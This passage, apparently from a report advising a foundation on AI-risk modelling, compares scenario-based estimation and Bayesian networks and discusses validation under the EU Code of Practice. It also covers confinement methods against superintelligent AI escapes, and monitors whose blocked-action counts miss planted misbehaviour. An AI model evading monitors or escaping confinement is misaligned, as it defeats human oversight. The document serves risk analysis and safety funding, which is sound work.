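In the toy race, safety gains nothing if AI speeds up safety and capabilities work equally. Anthropic's figures on safety spending offer some evidence on whether it does. In one week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI itself drove. The higher share in AI-driven work is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it covers one week at one company. Business Today also reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment.

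### What regulators ask for

Some companies now have to produce risk models even if no one can validate them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories that develop the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that the Code gives high-level examples of risk estimates but little guidance on how to present uncertainty or multiple possible paths to harm. They describe risk modelling for frontier AI as "nascent" compared with nuclear safety.

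Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and publish figures that nobody can compare. In an earlier example, the same lack of information produced a risk estimate of 25% in a two-step tree and 1.6% in a six-step one.

Jackson and colleagues compare two candidate methods. One, scenario-based estimation, starts from a particular attack, such as ransomware against small firms. The analyst estimates how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, first without AI and then with it. If attackers try 50 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $10 million of damage with each success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 80 and the success rate to 5%, the expected damage is $40 million a year. The method shows which step AI changes most, and so where a safeguard might help.

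The other method uses a Bayesian network to represent how attackers' abilities, defences and AI capabilities together determine whether the risk exceeds a set threshold. A result above the threshold could trigger a pause or an audit, so the method suits a regulator who has to decide whether the risk is too high. But it has the drawbacks of any Bayesian network, and experts have to supply many of the probabilities.

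Scenario-based estimation works poorly for superintelligence because there is no yearly count of takeoffs and no baseline without AI. A Bayesian network works better because it can represent shared causes, but the number of possible links grows quickly as inputs are added. Jackson and colleagues note that ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated. The 30 ways that goal safety can fail in ASI-PATH have 435 such pairs.

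Workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several models for different questions. A model for enforcing a threshold has to be clear near the threshold, while a model for choosing safeguards has to represent causes correctly. Even good models that companies build to satisfy the Code may therefore be of little use to the foundation.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest combining models as weather forecasters do, giving more weight to those that have predicted better. Forecasters learn every day which models were right, but nobody can yet say which model of superintelligence deserves more weight, so the weights would be opinions. It seems better to show each model's results separately.

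The workshop did not settle what standard of validation would be both achievable and good enough. Participants suggested that modellers should record every assumption with its evidence, and should update the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, not only on a fixed schedule. Developers could build the basic risk models and outside evaluators could challenge them, provided that nobody audits a model they helped to build.

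### When to rely on the model

The foundation can trust a comparison most when both options act on the same step, because they are more likely to share errors, and shared errors cancel. Suppose tests on current AI systems suggest that confinement method A prevents 20% of escapes and method B prevents 10%. If tests make every confinement method look twice as good as it would be against an ASI, the true figures are 10% and 5%, and A is still better. But if the alternative to A is alignment research that cuts failures of goal safety by 15%, the same correction puts A behind, because its figure falls from 20% to 10% while the figure for alignment research stays at 15%. Before choosing between options on different branches, the foundation should check whether the option that looks better would stay ahead if its own evidence were wrong by a factor of two or three.

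Near-term effects are easier to predict, and the foundation can soon correct a bad prediction. Within a couple of years, it can find out whether a campaign changed a law and whether auditors found anything. The effect on a takeoff in 2035 also depends on whether companies fix what the auditors find and whether the fixes still work on a very different system. If the analyst can estimate each of these four steps only to within a factor of 1.5, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of five.

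A model is also more useful for continuous monitoring than for a ranking that the foundation makes once and keeps for years. OpenAI's September report gives an example of an assumption that monitoring could correct. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class training and experiments in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the cut. The figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. An analyst who assumed the restriction had slowed the company's research as a whole would have greatly overestimated its effect, although moving work to less dangerous models may still have lowered the risk.

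The foundation could keep a short list of such assumptions and decide in advance which observations would make it reconsider its grants.

| Assumption in the model | Evidence from 2026 | Reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting one model slows a company's research overall | Other models absorbed about 85% of the cut | Restrictions on the most capable models mostly shift work elsewhere |
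| People lead most AI research | Claude led 26% of it at Anthropic in August | AI leads most of it, or starts to work without supervision |
| Monitors catch dangerous actions | Anthropic's figures count blocked actions, not missed ones | Planted misbehaviour often gets through |
| A law covers every important project | Illinois exempts developers with low revenue | One major project moves out of reach, which was enough to reverse the earlier ranking of the campaign and the grant |

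The checklist below applies the same reasoning to the choices that a funder is likely to face.

| Choice | Does a process model help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Between two options on the same step | Yes | Other steps cancel out, and so do many errors in the evidence |
| Between options on different branches | Only if one leads by a wide margin | Errors on one branch don't cancel errors on the other |
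| Between options by their effects over the next year or two | Yes | Events will soon show whether the estimates were right |
| Between options by their effects on a distant takeoff | A little, mostly to show the direction of an effect | Uncertainty grows with each step, and the steps themselves may change |
| Which events to monitor | Yes | The tree suggests precursors, and break-even values show which changes matter |
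| A fixed ranking for the next ten years | No | ASI-PATH's single launch was out of date within ten years |
| Which question to study next | Yes | The analyst only needs to know which answers would reverse the choice |
| Whether an AI system is safe enough to release | No, not on its own | A tree with missing branches can understate the risk |
| Whether to fund work on AI or on pandemics | Only roughly | The overall size of the risk no longer cancels out, and estimates of it differ widely |
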